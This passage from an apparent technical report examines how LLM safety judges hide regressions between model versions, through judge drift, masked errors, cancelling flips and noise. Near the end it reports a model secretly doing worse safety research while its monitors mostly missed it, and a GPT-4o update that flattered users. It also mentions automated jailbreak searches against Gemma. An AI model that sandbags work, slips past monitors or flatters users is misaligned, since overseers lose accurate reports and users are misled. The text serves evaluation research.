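The naive comparison is between 4 and 6 percent, an apparent rise of 2 points. On the same old responses, however, the new judge reports 3 points more than the old one. The model itself improved by 1 point according to either judge:

6 − 4 = (7 − 4) + (6 − 7)

If the two rows showed different changes, the gap between the judges would depend on the version, so subtracting a constant would not remove it.

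These shifts can be large. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer judges on the same 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national secondary school exam, scored from 0 to 1,000. A negative number means the newer judge was harsher.

| Change of judge | Average shift in score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
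| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 |

The direction was unpredictable even within the Sonnet line. A school that switched its judge from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two equally good year groups would have seen scores drop by 133 points. Adjusting each judge with 100 human-scored essays removed that false decline on average, although individual adjustments were still off by several points.

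Sunkavalli also calculated how many essays both versions must re-score to reveal a shift. Twenty were enough to detect four of the five changes at least 86 percent of the time, while the 19-point change needed about 100. Safe-or-unsafe verdicts contain less information than scores out of 1,000, so a safety team will probably need more responses. If a new judge changes 3 percent of verdicts, there is a 54 percent chance that none of the verdicts on a set of 20 responses will change.

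The average difference between two judge versions can also hide a worse problem. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared how three pairs of open models scored machine-learning research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 by 0.30 standard deviations on 48 specially chosen proposals, but by only 0.11 on the wider collection, where the difference could have been chance. Gemma 4 was much harsher on weak proposals and more generous to strong ones, and these shifts partly cancelled out in the average. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93 percent of proposals the same score, although it wrote a specific justification for each.

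Zhang and Yang recommend a different response to each kind of change. If the new judge has only shifted the scale, the developer can recalibrate it. If it ranks items in a different order, the developer has to score the old items again. If it no longer distinguishes good from bad, the developer should not use it. In a safety test, this last kind of judge would call almost everything safe. Delta-only review would then be especially misleading, because there would be hardly any changed items to review.

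They also had each judge score the proposals a second time to measure how much change came from noise. Between the two Qwen versions, 37 percent of the top-ranked proposals changed. When the same version scored the proposals again, about 25 percent changed, which leaves about 12 percentage points attributable to the update.

None of this shows whether the new judge is better. Testing that requires true labels. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, had successive versions of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama models grade how relevant a passage was to a search query, and compared the grades with human ones. Newer versions were not consistently better. With one set of instructions, replacing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini reduced exact agreement with the human grades from 56 to 36 percent on one dataset and from 60 to 39 percent on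 another. With a more detailed rubric, the same replacement raised agreement on both.

Yu and colleagues say that GPT-5 Mini, under the first instructions, lost 28.0 percent of its predecessor's correct judgments. That cannot be right, because such a loss would lower agreement by only about 16 points (28 percent of 56 or 60), and agreement fell by 20 to 22. The figure makes sense as a share of all judgments, which means GPT-5 Mini got wrong nearly half of what its predecessor had got right. Updates that raised overall agreement also introduced errors. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite agreed with people more often than version 3.1 did, but it turned 5.7 percent of judgments from right to wrong.

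*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) covers four sizes of Qwen3 and four MiniMax releases on four datasets. Zhang and Yang report only one reliable gain in accuracy, between the two smallest Qwen models.

A developer can therefore use a fixed set of responses with human labels to check the judge. Because the responses never change, any change in their verdicts must come from the judge, and comparing the verdicts with the labels shows whether the judge has become more or less accurate. *Who Drifted* (2026) uses such a set to decide whether a change in live monitoring results comes from the product or from its judge. The method worked on two real changes of judge, an unannounced version update and a switch to stricter instructions.

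Developers should re-score responses while they still have both judges. During Sunkavalli's study, the provider cut off access to Claude Sonnet 4 after the Portuguese essays, so that model never completed the English ones. A team in that position can still run its new judge on old responses, if it saved them, and compare the results with the stored verdicts. But it can no longer run the old judge on anything new or measure how noisy that judge was.

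The overlap also lets people find old mistakes by reviewing the stored responses on which the two judges disagree. Some of these responses may have had the same wrong verdict for several releases.

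## Masked regressions: when safety changes and the verdict does not

Unlike persistent judge errors, masked regressions do not cancel out when a developer compares two versions. Software testers have studied a similar problem for decades, in which a program runs faulty code and still passes its tests.

### How a fault stays hidden in a program

*An Empirical Analysis of Blind Tests* (Baral and Offutt, 2019) explains that a test exposes a fault only if four things happen. The test has to reach the faulty code. That code has to infect the program's internal state, for example by storing a wrong number. The wrong value has to propagate to the output. The oracle then has to reveal the failure by checking the part of the output that is wrong.

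Jahangirova, Clark and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Failed Error Propagation in Java Programs*, show how propagation can fail, with a function much like this one:

```python
def f_right(x):
    x = x + 2
    return x % 4      # remainder after dividing by 4

def f_faulty(x):
    x = 3 * x         # wrong: should be x + 2
    return x % 4
```

| Input | Stored value, right program | Stored value, faulty program | Output, right program | Output, faulty program |
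|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 12 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 7 | 15 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The input 4 exposes the fault. With 5, the faulty program stores 15 instead of 7, but both numbers leave a remainder of 3 in the last line, so the output is still correct. With 1, the wrong formula happens to give the right value. The fault stays hidden for every positive odd number, so a tester who tried only 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 would pass the program.

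Testers call it coincidental correctness when a program runs faulty code but still produces the right output. *Coincidental Correctness in the Defects4J Benchmark* (Abou Assi, Trad and colleagues, 2018) calls it weak if the internal state never goes wrong, as with the input 1, and strong if a wrong state disappears before the output, as with 5. Jahangirova's team calls the strong form failed error propagation.

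Regressions are easier to hide in programs that have many acceptable outputs. Patel (2017), in *The Interlocutory Tool Box*, describes a program that shuffles a list by swapping randomly chosen items. A faulty version never moves the last item, but any one of its results could have come from the correct program, so a tester cannot reject it by looking at a single output. The same problem applies to a language model's answers, because a judge can check only whether an answer is acceptable, not whether it is the right one.

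How often a fault goes unnoticed depends on how far it is from the output being checked. Jahangirova and colleagues ran individual methods with real bugs from six Java projects 258,372 times and never saw a wrong internal state disappear before the method finished. When they ran a whole program, a JavaScript compiler, and checked only its final output, the error disappeared in 60 of 528 runs (11.4 percent), although 41 of those 60 involved the same bug. Abou Assi and colleagues used the same collection of bugs with the projects' own tests. For every failing test, they counted 38 that were strongly coincidentally correct, meaning that the test passed even though the fault had corrupted the program's state. They found such tests more often among those that exercise more of a program, which may explain why their result differs from the single-method one. In two further programs, every wrong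 state they tracked disappeared after it had left the faulty function.

An error that does reach the output can still go unnoticed. Baral and Offutt report on 93 tests that had made a program visibly fail. In 28 of them, the assertion did not check the part of the output that was wrong, so the test passed. Full-time testers missed the failure in 9 of their 17 tests and undergraduates in 4 of their 30, though these groups are too small to conclude much about the effect of experience.

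### The same conditions in a safety test

| Condition | In a program | In a safety regression test | Result if it is not met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | The test runs the faulty code | A prompt triggers the behaviour that got worse | Gap in the test set |
| Infect | The internal state becomes wrong | The new response or action is unsafe | No regression on this prompt |
| Propagate | The wrong value reaches the output | The harm is visible in the material the judge receives | Masked regression |
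| Reveal | The oracle checks the wrong value | The judge calls the response unsafe | Masked regression |

Propagation can fail when the model is an agent, which takes actions such as looking up records or changing files before it answers. If the agent skips a safety check but still gives an acceptable answer, a judge that reads only the answer will miss the skipped check. The last condition can fail even when the judge sees every action and the answer, because a more capable version may write more convincing unsafe responses.

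The table assumes that the judge correctly passed the old response. A false alarm on the old response can also mask a regression. Suppose the old version refused a dangerous request and explained the danger, and the judge wrongly flagged the refusal. The new version gives instructions, and the judge rightly flags them. The verdict is "unsafe" both times, so delta-only review treats the item as unchanged.

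If *m* is the miss rate, *f* is the false-alarm rate and the judge's errors on the two responses are independent, the judge masks a regression with probability

(1 − *f*)*m* + *f*(1 − *m*)

The first term covers a miss on the new response, and the second covers a false alarm on the old one. The judge in the *SARSteer* check has a miss rate of 1.6 percent and a false-alarm rate of 13.7 percent, so it would mask 14.9 percent of regressions, more than a developer who chose it for its low miss rate would expect. False alarms on the old response would account for nine-tenths of the masked regressions.

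Harm can also get worse without changing the label. The old version might answer a question about poisons with a vague hint and the new version with a full recipe. Both responses are unsafe, so the true label is the same and this is not strictly a masked regression. But the new response is more dangerous, and a test with only two labels cannot record the difference, however good the judge is. A severity scale would record it, if the judge can apply the scale reliably.

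### Clinical errors that leave the answer unchanged

Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, tested what judges miss when an agent's final answer looks fine. The agents looked up laboratory results and ordered drugs, tests and referrals in a simulated electronic health record system. Ghafouri made 416 copies of 193 runs that two automatic checks had confirmed as correct, and planted one error in each copy. The errors included using another patient's record, multiplying a dose by ten, and skipping a laboratory test that should have come before an order. About three-quarters of the errors left the final answer unchanged.

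Each pair works like a small regression test, with the correct run as the old version and the faulty one as the new. Six open-weight language models judged every run separately. Ghafouri measured how much more often they flagged the faulty runs than the correct originals. A score of 1 means that they flagged every faulty run and no correct one, and 0 means that the error made no difference to how often they raised a flag. These are the average scores when the judges had instructions to examine each step:

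| Material the judge received | Score, answer unchanged | Score, answer changed | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| The same, plus the agent's actions | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| The same, plus the replies from the record system | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| The same, plus the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

In the first row, the score had to be near zero for errors that left the answer unchanged, because the judge received the same text for both runs. The judges still flagged over half of all runs, so someone who looked only at the faulty runs might have concluded that the judges caught half the errors.

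Seeing the system's replies helped the judges most, because they need the real laboratory value to notice that an agent has misreported it. Misreported values were still the hardest errors to catch. With the full record, including the agent's reasoning, a majority of the judges flagged only 35 percent of them, and the judges did better without the reasoning. Ghafouri also read 40 explanations for wrong "safe" verdicts. In nine, the judge wrote that the reported value contradicted the record but still passed the run.

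Checks written in ordinary code also missed errors. The benchmark's built-in grader missed all 38 skipped laboratory tests but caught every other planted error. A stricter checker that read the whole record caught all 38 but missed all 60 wrong medical codes. Detection rose to 97 percent when a run counted as faulty if either this checker or a majority of the judges flagged it.

These rates apply to errors that a researcher planted, one per run, in one simulated system. They don't show how often a model update introduces such errors. The best hint comes from the unaltered runs, where the stricter checker flagged 9 of the 587 runs that the grader had passed. In each of those 9, the agent was right not to place an order but had never looked up the result that would justify that decision.

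### When error rates depend on the version

An unchanged judge may miss a tenth of the old version's unsafe responses and a third of the new version's. This is version-dependent judge error, which statisticians call differential misclassification. It occurs in the 2,000-prompt example, where the judge catches 67.9 percent of the old version's unsafe responses and 59.4 percent of the new version's.

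The size of the distortion follows from the formula for the reported unsafe rate, *π*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *π*)*f*, where *π* is the true rate. The subscript 0 marks the old version and 1 the new one. The quantity *J*₀ = 1 − *m*₀ − *f*₀ measures how well the judge separates the old version's unsafe responses from its safe ones. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags both equally often. The old reported rate is *f*₀ + *J*₀*π*₀, and the new one has the same form.

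Subtract the old rate from the new, and replace *m*₁ with *m*₀ + Δ*m* and *f*₁ with *f*₀ + Δ*f*. After rearranging:

**reported change = *J*₀ × true change + (1 − *π*₁)Δ*f* − *π*₁Δ*m***

If the error rates are the same for both versions, only the first term remains. A judge that is better than chance then understates the change but gets its direction right. When the error rates differ between versions, the other two terms can shift the measured change in either direction.

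Suppose the true unsafe rate rises from 10 to 12 percent, and the judge misses 20 percent of the old version's unsafe responses and flags 5 percent of its safe ones.

| | Old version | New version, same error rates | New version, miss rate 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| True unsafe rate | 10% | 12% | 12% |
| Reported unsafe rate | 12.5% | 14.0% | 11.6% |
| Reported change | | +1.5 points | −0.9 points |

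If the judge's error rates stay the same, it reports 0.75 × 2 = 1.5 points of the 2-point rise. If its miss rate doubles, it misses another 0.12 × 20 = 2.4 points, and a real decline in safety looks like an improvement. The reported change reverses direction once the miss rate on the new version exceeds 32.5 percent.

When harms are rare, the reported rate depends mostly on the judge's false alarms. If only 1 percent of responses are unsafe, a 20-point increase in the judge's miss rate lowers the reported rate by just 0.2 points, while a one-point increase in its false-alarm rate raises the reported rate by almost a full point. The judge can therefore stop recognising many unsafe responses with hardly any change in the reported rate.

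### Thirty-five coding agents and three fixed judges

The most detailed study of version-dependent error concerns coding, where a judge's verdict can be checked by running the program's tests. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) used published attempts by 35 agents to fix real problems in open-source Python projects. The agents shared a simple framework but differed in models and settings. For 250 of these problems, judges read the description and the agent's patch (the proposed change to the code) and decided whether the patch solved the problem, without being able to run it. Li planned to use four judges, but Claude Opus 5.5 became unavailable partway through, so the main results cover the other three.

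In this study, a positive verdict means success. A false positive is therefore a failed patch that the judge accepted, which corresponds to a miss in a safety test. A false negative is a working patch that the judge rejected, which corresponds to a false alarm.

| Judge | Failed patches accepted, median agent | Range across agents | Working patches rejected, median agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 7.5–95.0% | 9.6% |
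| GPT-5 mini | 66.0% | 9.5–90.0% | 13.1% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40.0% | 2.0–69.0% | 22.2% |

Some of this range could come from the agents failing on different problems. To rule that out, Li shuffled the agent labels among patches for the same problem with the same test result. If a judge's errors did not depend on the agent, the shuffling would make no difference. For all three judges, the real differences between agents were larger than those in any of 9,999 shuffles.

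The judges were most lenient towards the failures of the best agents. On the same problems, they accepted failed patches from the stronger half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than those from the weaker half. The rank correlation between an agent's success rate and the judges' leniency towards its failures averaged 0.82. Li later repeated the test with eight agents built on another framework, OpenHands, and found a correlation of 0.94, though on the same 250 problems.

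Nobody knows why. Li suspected that judges accept near misses, and so expected more wrong acceptances on problems that many other agents had solved, but found fewer. Li also ran a randomized experiment to test whether agents' confident summaries were persuading the judges. Showing judges each agent's closing message changed their acceptance of failed patches by an average of between −1.5 and +0.6 points, depending on the judge, and none of the changes was distinguishable from zero.

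### What the leniency did to release decisions

Li chose 20 pairs of successive versions, such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, before seeing any verdicts. With three judges, that made 60 comparisons. The judges overstated the new version's gain by 2.8 points on average. In one pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given a new framework version and more reasoning effort. The share of problems solved fell by 0.4 points according to the tests, but rose by 8.0 points according to GPT-5 mini's verdicts and by 9.6 according to GPT-6 Sol's.

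Li then checked whether the judge and the tests would lead a developer to the same decision (better, worse or inconclusive). The decisions differed in 11 of the 60 comparisons. In eight, the judge showed a significant improvement that the tests did not confirm, and in the other three it missed one that the tests showed.

Those 11 disagreements are not evidence that the judge's errors depend on the version. Li simulated a judge with similar accuracy whose errors did not depend on the version, and it disagreed with the tests in about 33 percent of comparisons, compared with 18 percent for the actual judge. The actual judge probably disagreed less often because its leniency towards stronger agents exaggerates real improvements, making them easier to detect. Direct measurement gives better evidence, since the version-dependent part of the error was statistically detectable in 32 of the 60 comparisons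 (53 percent), compared with about 1 percent for the simulated judge.

The tests found no significant decline in any of the 20 pairs, so the study could not observe a judge missing an overall decline, the case a safety team fears most. The same paper offers some evidence about individual regressions from a different dataset of 1,106 runs by web-browsing agents, which experts labelled as successes or failures. Language-model judges and other automatic evaluators accepted 13.0 percent of failed runs when both agents in a pair failed the task, and 21.8 percent when only one did. A regression is a failure on a task that the old version handled well, so a judge's overall miss rate may understate how many regressions it masks. Li warns that the expert labels may also contain more mistakes on tasks where only one agent failed.

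The coding tests are sometimes wrong too. Li had another model, GPT-5.5, review 175 patches that failed the tests but were accepted by most judges, and it agreed with the judges on 41. These 41 cases were no more common for strong agents than for weak ones, which suggests that faulty tests do not explain the trend, but no person has checked the patches. The study is also observational, and stronger agents differ from weaker ones in many ways. It shows that a fixed judge can become more lenient as models improve, but a failed patch is not an unsafe response, so whether safety judges also become more lenient has to be measured separately.

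The majority verdict of the three judges still had a detectable version-dependent error in 11 of the 20 pairs. Its average error was 4.3 points, compared with 3.8 for a single judge. Voting could not cancel the judges' errors because all three erred in the same direction. Averaging their stated probabilities reduced the average error to 3.0 points.

### A reversed comparison in customer service

In another test, the judges did lean in opposite directions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o each handled 155 airline and retail customer-service tasks four times, and the reference was whether the database ended in the correct state. On the retail tasks, GPT-4o did 9.0 points worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet by that reference, but 17.8 points better according to GPT-6 Sol, with a 95 percent interval from 11.8 to 24.1.

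Li traced part of this to one rule. The written policy prohibited agents from using a tool and replying to the customer in the same turn. Claude broke this rule 7.4 times per successful retail conversation, and GPT-4o about 0.5 times. GPT-6 Sol rejected 350 of Claude's successful conversations, and about a third of its explanations cited the rule. It also rejected 236 of GPT-4o's, but none of those explanations cited the rule.

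Whether these rejections are errors depends on the standard. The judge was instructed to check the policy, but the reference did not take it into account. A safety team can run into the same disagreement when a new version behaves differently, if the team has not decided whether a harmless breach of procedure counts as unsafe.

The problem in this comparison of two companies' models was false alarms on successful work, not masked regressions. Delta-only review would have worked well here, because many conversations had a different verdict for each model, and a reviewer who opened a few of them would soon have noticed the rule. Li also reduced the retail error to 0.5 points by counting a conversation as successful only if at least three of the four judges accepted it.

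### Why the old version's error rates do not carry over

A developer who knows a judge's error rates can correct for them. Solving the formula for the reported rate gives

true rate = (reported rate − *f*) / (1 − *m* − *f*)

which epidemiologists know as the Rogan–Gladen correction. It is tempting to measure *m* and *f* once, on labelled responses from the old version, and reuse them. In the earlier example this works perfectly if the error rates stay the same: (14.0 − 5)/0.75 = 12 percent.

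If the miss rate has doubled, the correction gives (11.6 − 5)/0.75 = 8.8 percent, although the true rate is 12 percent. The developer reports that the unsafe rate fell by 1.2 points, when it actually rose by 2. The uncorrected figures showed a fall of 0.9 points. The correction removes the understatement caused by an imperfect judge, but it also divides the version-dependent error by *J*₀, which makes that error a third larger when *J*₀ is 0.75 and four times as large when *J*₀ is 0.25.

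The coding judges' typical *J*₀ values ranged from 0.19 to 0.38. When Li reused the old versions' error rates, the average error in the comparison rose from 3.8 to 19.5 points, and the result got worse in 59 of the 60 cases. Over a third of the corrected success rates fell below 0 or above 100 percent, so Li had to cut them off at those limits.

Some of the increase in error came from chance, because the correction also magnifies sampling error. Reusing the rates made the average error 1.7 times as large for the simulated judge whose errors did not depend on the version, and 5.2 times as large for the real judges. The size of the increase is uncertain, and it was much smaller for Claude Opus 5.5 on the patches it judged before the outage, where the error rose from 3.5 to 5.2 points.

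The correction is valid if the error rates come from the new version's own responses, so people have to label some of those responses at each release. A fixed set of old responses with human labels is a good way to detect a change in the judge, but it cannot replace these new labels. It contains nothing the new version wrote, so the judge can score perfectly on it and still miss the new version's unsafe responses.

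### Cases from OpenAI

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The offline evaluations had generally looked good, and users in a small trial had liked the model. Some expert testers had said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, a decision it later called wrong.

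None of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. This was a gap in the test set, not a masked regression, because neither version received a verdict on sycophancy. Some replies in the existing tests may have been sycophantic, and a person reading them might have noticed, but OpenAI does not say whether any were.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes another gap. Staff trying out a model trained for long tasks saw new kinds of failure that the existing pre-release evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from these failures and added monitoring of whole runs. Reading more of the unchanged items would not have revealed the behaviour if no prompt in the old tests triggered it.

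In November 2026, OpenAI also reported that one of its models had secretly done worse work on some safety research and that its monitors had mostly missed this. This case is closer to a masked regression because the monitors did cover the work.

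## Compensating changes: when opposite movements cancel in the score

In the table of old and new verdicts, *b* is the number of prompts that got worse and *c* is the number that got better. A developer who compares two totals learns the net change, *b* − *c*. The gross change is *b* + *c*.

*Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) compared small versions of Qwen 2.5 and its successor, Qwen 3. Each model answered 2,000 multiple-choice exam questions ten times. Accuracy rose by 2.8 points from the old model to the new one. Qwen 3 did reliably better on 306 questions and reliably worse on 254, for a net change of 52 and a gross change of 560. On at least half of those 560 questions, the number of right answers out of ten changed by nine or more. Qwen 3 gained in economics, physics and psychology and lost in law.

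### Three ways for a total to stay level

Each of these invented cases has 1,000 prompts and a score that does not move.

| What cancels | Truly unsafe, old → new | Judge's count, old → new | Changed items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes on some prompts, regressions on others | 50 → 50 | 50 → 50 | 40 |
| One harm category improves, another worsens | 50 → 50 | 50 → 50 | 50 |
| More harm, weaker detection | 50 → 80 | 40 → 40 | 0 |

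In the top row, the new version fixes 20 prompts and breaks 20 others, and the judge labels everything correctly. Someone who reads every changed item finds all 40, but someone who waits for the total to move opens none of them because the total stays the same.

In the middle row, unsafe responses about cybersecurity fall from 40 to 15 while those about self-harm rise from 10 to 35. Reviewers can also find this shift by reading the changed items, and separate totals for each category show it before anyone reads a response.

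In the bottom row, the judge flags 40 of the old version's 50 unsafe responses. The new version is still unsafe on those 50 prompts and becomes unsafe on 30 more. The judge flags only the same 40, so its detection rate falls from 80 to 50 percent. This version-dependent judge error leaves no changed items. If the judge's misses were random instead, 40 verdicts would change, and reviewers would find only 15 of the 30 regressions. They would also find that all 20 apparent fixes were still unsafe, which should make them suspect the judge.

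Google's open Gemma models are a probable real case of one category worsening while the total improves. Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, used an automated search to develop jailbreaks against each generation. The share that produced harmful content fell from 19.0 percent for Gemma 2 to 12.3 percent for Gemma 4. For cybercrime it fell from 47.2 to 1.9 percent, but for misinformation it rose from 16.7 to 52.8 percent. The 52.8 percent figure is uncertain because it averages three runs with a standard deviation of 30.9 points, and a larger judge model agreed with six of the nine harmful verdicts on misinformation that it checked. The search also produced different attacks for each model, so the results can't be compared item by item.

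### Negative flips

A negative flip is an item that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. The idea grew out of work on backward compatibility in software, where an update must still work with whatever people built around the old version. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) applied backward compatibility to people's habits. In their example, a doctor has learned to trust a 95 percent accurate system on elderly patients. The developer replaces it with a 98 percent accurate one, but the doctor doesn't know that the new system makes its mistakes on elderly patients.

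Bansal and colleagues tested how an AI update affects the people who rely on it. Paid online workers had to spot defective objects, either by accepting an AI's advice or by working out the answer at a cost. Halfway through, the AI's accuracy rose from 80 to 85 percent. When the better AI made errors in new places, the teams did worse than they would have with no update. The researchers defined a compatibility score as the share of the old model's correct answers that the new one also gets right. In one test on predicting hospital deaths, a classifier trained on 5,000 examples ranked patients better than one trained on 200, but its compatibility score was 40 percent.

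*Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) defined the negative flip rate as the share of all items that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. Some later papers divide by only the items the old model got right, which gives a larger number. The paper compared two image classifiers that differed only in their random starting values. Both were right on 78.3 percent of the images, but they differed on 10.4 percent. If the flips balance, replacing one with the other introduces errors on 5.2 percent of the images with no gain in accuracy. In another experiment, training a new model to imitate the old one mainly where the old one was right cut the negative flip rate from 6.44 to 2.35 percent, with almost the same overall accuracy.

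*Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (Xie, Lai and colleagues, 2021) found negative flips throughout a standard set of language tests. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) found that changing only the random training seed produced a negative flip rate of at least 1.55 percent, and that the rate could exceed the gain in accuracy.

All these studies had answer keys. In a safety test, a negative flip is a response that actually went from safe to unsafe, but cell *b* of the verdict table contains every response whose verdict changed from safe to unsafe, whether or not the response itself did.

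### Compressed models that kept their accuracy

The best-known demonstration for language models comes from studying compression, which makes a model cheaper to run, often by storing its numbers less precisely. Developers used to accept a compressed model if its accuracy held. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) tried six compression methods on seven tests. Accuracy stayed within 2 points of the original, but up to 13.6 percent of answers flipped between right and wrong. In open-ended conversation, the compressed models with many flips performed significantly worse than the originals.

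The balance between flips is surprising because there are usually more right answers to lose than wrong ones to repair, and a changed wrong answer can land on another wrong option. Dutta and colleagues explained it by the margin between a model's top option and its second. Wrong answers tend to have thin margins, so a small disturbance changes them more easily. In one compressed version of Llama 2 70B, 13.2 percent of the wrong answers changed, compared with 5.0 percent of the right ones.

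There is less reason to expect fixes and regressions to balance in a safety test. If 950 responses are safe and 50 are unsafe, a disturbance produces equal numbers of each only if an unsafe response is 19 times as likely to change as a safe one. Otherwise, compression alone will probably raise the unsafe count.

### Trying to predict which items will regress

If an easily computed signal identified the prompts likely to regress, reviewers could read those whether or not the verdict changed. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, from August 2026, tested for such a signal on five updates within the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, plus a larger jump from Llama 2 to Llama 3. The tasks were two multiple-choice exams, two sets of math problems and two sets of programming problems.

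Each version gave one answer per question, always choosing the most likely next word. The researchers kept the questions that the old version had answered correctly and tried to predict which ones the new version would get wrong. They scored each signal by the probability that it ranks a random regression above a random answer that stayed correct, so guessing scores 0.5. The baseline was the new version's confidence, and another signal counted as useful only if adding it to this baseline improved the score.

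On the larger multiple-choice exam, confidence alone scored 0.82 to 0.85, and other uncertainty signals rarely helped. On harder mathematics and on programming, the most frequent gains came from comparing the probabilities the two versions assigned to the same text, but the size and direction of the effect varied from update to update. The scores also depended on knowing which old answers were right. Without that filter, the score for confidence on the same exam fell to between 0.59 and 0.63. A safety team that has only a judge's verdicts is closer to the unfiltered case.

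The researchers also tried sending the riskiest tenth of questions back to the old model. They ran three trials, using signals they had picked after seeing the results, and only one trial produced a clear net gain, of 1.8 points. Sending questions back to the old model undoes fixes as well as regressions.

In their data, accuracy on 3,000 exam questions fell by 0.6 points between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, or about 18 questions. Llama 3.1 got 277 of the 951 questions that Llama 3 had answered correctly wrong, so it must have correctly answered about 259 that Llama 3 had missed. Cacioli tested the same update on 2,000 questions from the same exam, with different settings, and found a gain of 1.6 points. When the net change is this small relative to the number of answers that changed, the choice of questions and settings can determine whether the score rises or falls.

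### What a test shows when flips balance

If *b* equals *c*, McNemar's statistic is zero, and the test finds no evidence that the two versions differ in their rate of unsafe verdicts. This is weaker than evidence that the two rates are equal.

With *N* prompts and balanced flips, an approximate 95 percent interval for the difference is

0 ± 1.96 × √(*b* + *c*) / *N*

For 40 changed items among 1,000 prompts, the interval around the net change is plus or minus 1.2 points. The net change on those prompts is zero, but the unsafe rate across the wider range of requests they represent could have risen from 5 percent to 6.2 percent. The interval widens as more items change, so an unchanged score is weaker evidence of equal safety when many items changed than when few did.

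A small test can fail to reach significance even when all the results go in the same direction. With five regressions and no fixes, the exact test gives a probability of 6.25 percent, above the usual 5 percent threshold for significance. In Mitra's comparison, attack success was 14.7 points higher for Gemma 3 than for Gemma 2, and every Gemma 3 run was worse than every Gemma 2 run. But with three runs per model, the test Mitra used could not have given a probability below 10 percent.

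To claim that the new version is no worse, a developer has to choose the largest acceptable rise in advance and show that the upper end of the confidence interval is below it. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test. If 4 percent of items change and the flips balance exactly, ruling out a rise of half a percentage point with 95 percent confidence takes about 4,330 prompts.

The test's result also depends on which prompts are pooled. In the example with two harm categories, the pooled prompts include 25 regressions and 25 fixes, so the test detects no net change. The self-harm prompts alone include 25 regressions and no fixes. If regressions and fixes were equally likely, a split that uneven, in either direction, would occur about 6 times in 100 million.

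### SURE: release, block or escalate

*SURE* (Han, Jung and Lee, 2026) builds a release procedure around such a paired test, because an update can improve the total safety score while bringing back failures that an earlier version had suppressed. The procedure needs a frozen set of safety prompts, a declared "judge policy" that supplies the labels, and an exact test on the paired results, called the gate. The procedure then decides whether to release, block or escalate the update. It also produces a short audit card with the paired counts, the assumptions behind the judge policy, the gate's sensitivity to the choice of test, and a comparison with human labels.

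The evaluation covered 10 pairs of models and 12 policies, each using a single judge, for a total of 120 combinations. The gate rejected the update in 56 of them. Depending on the model pair, between 0 and 11 of the 12 policies blocked the update. Alternative paired tests agreed with the default test in 95 of 96 comparisons.

Han and colleagues contrast this range with the near-perfect agreement between the tests. The range alone does not show that the judges disagreed, because 0 and 11 out of 12 are both close to unanimous. Some updates may have been worse than others. Pairs that split the policies more evenly would be evidence of disagreement.

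The human audit is the more important result for delta-only review. Five people labelled 300 cases without seeing the judges' labels, and they agreed closely (a Fleiss kappa of 0.823, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give). Their labels showed that some judges had stable but uninformative policies, which the gate cannot detect from the verdicts. In an extreme case, a judge that calls nearly everything safe would let every update through.

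*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) tested four judges on 150 records of agents at work and found that rewriting a safety policy without changing its meaning changed some verdicts. GPT-5.4-mini was the judge least sensitive to these rewrites under one policy and the most sensitive under another. Developers therefore have to test a judge with the policy they plan to use.

### Flips that are only noise

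Some flips do not come from the update. A model chooses its words partly at random, so the same version can refuse a request on one run and comply on the next. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful prompts to four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, 20 times each, with different random seeds and temperatures. A judge labelled each response as a refusal, partial help or compliance. Depending on the model, 18 to 28 percent of prompts got more than one label. At temperature zero, 5 to 12 percent still got more than one label across five runs. These figures count any change within a set of runs, so two single runs would differ less often.

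Part of this noise comes from the judge. Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, examined aisev, an open-source safety test from Japan's AI Safety Institute, and found that the program never set its judge's temperature. The provider silently used its default of 1.0, and borderline items switched between pass and fail across identical runs.

To see what noise does, let *q*₀ be the probability that the old version gets an unsafe verdict on a prompt and *q*₁ the same probability for the new version. Both include the judge's randomness. With one response from each version, the verdict changes with probability

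*q*₀(1 − *q*₁) + *q*₁(1 − *q*₀)

If the probability of an unsafe verdict is 0.3 both before and after, the two verdicts will still differ 42 percent of the time. If the probability rises from 0.05 to 0.3, both verdicts will be "safe" 66.5 percent of the time, so a single comparison will usually show no change despite the sixfold increase.

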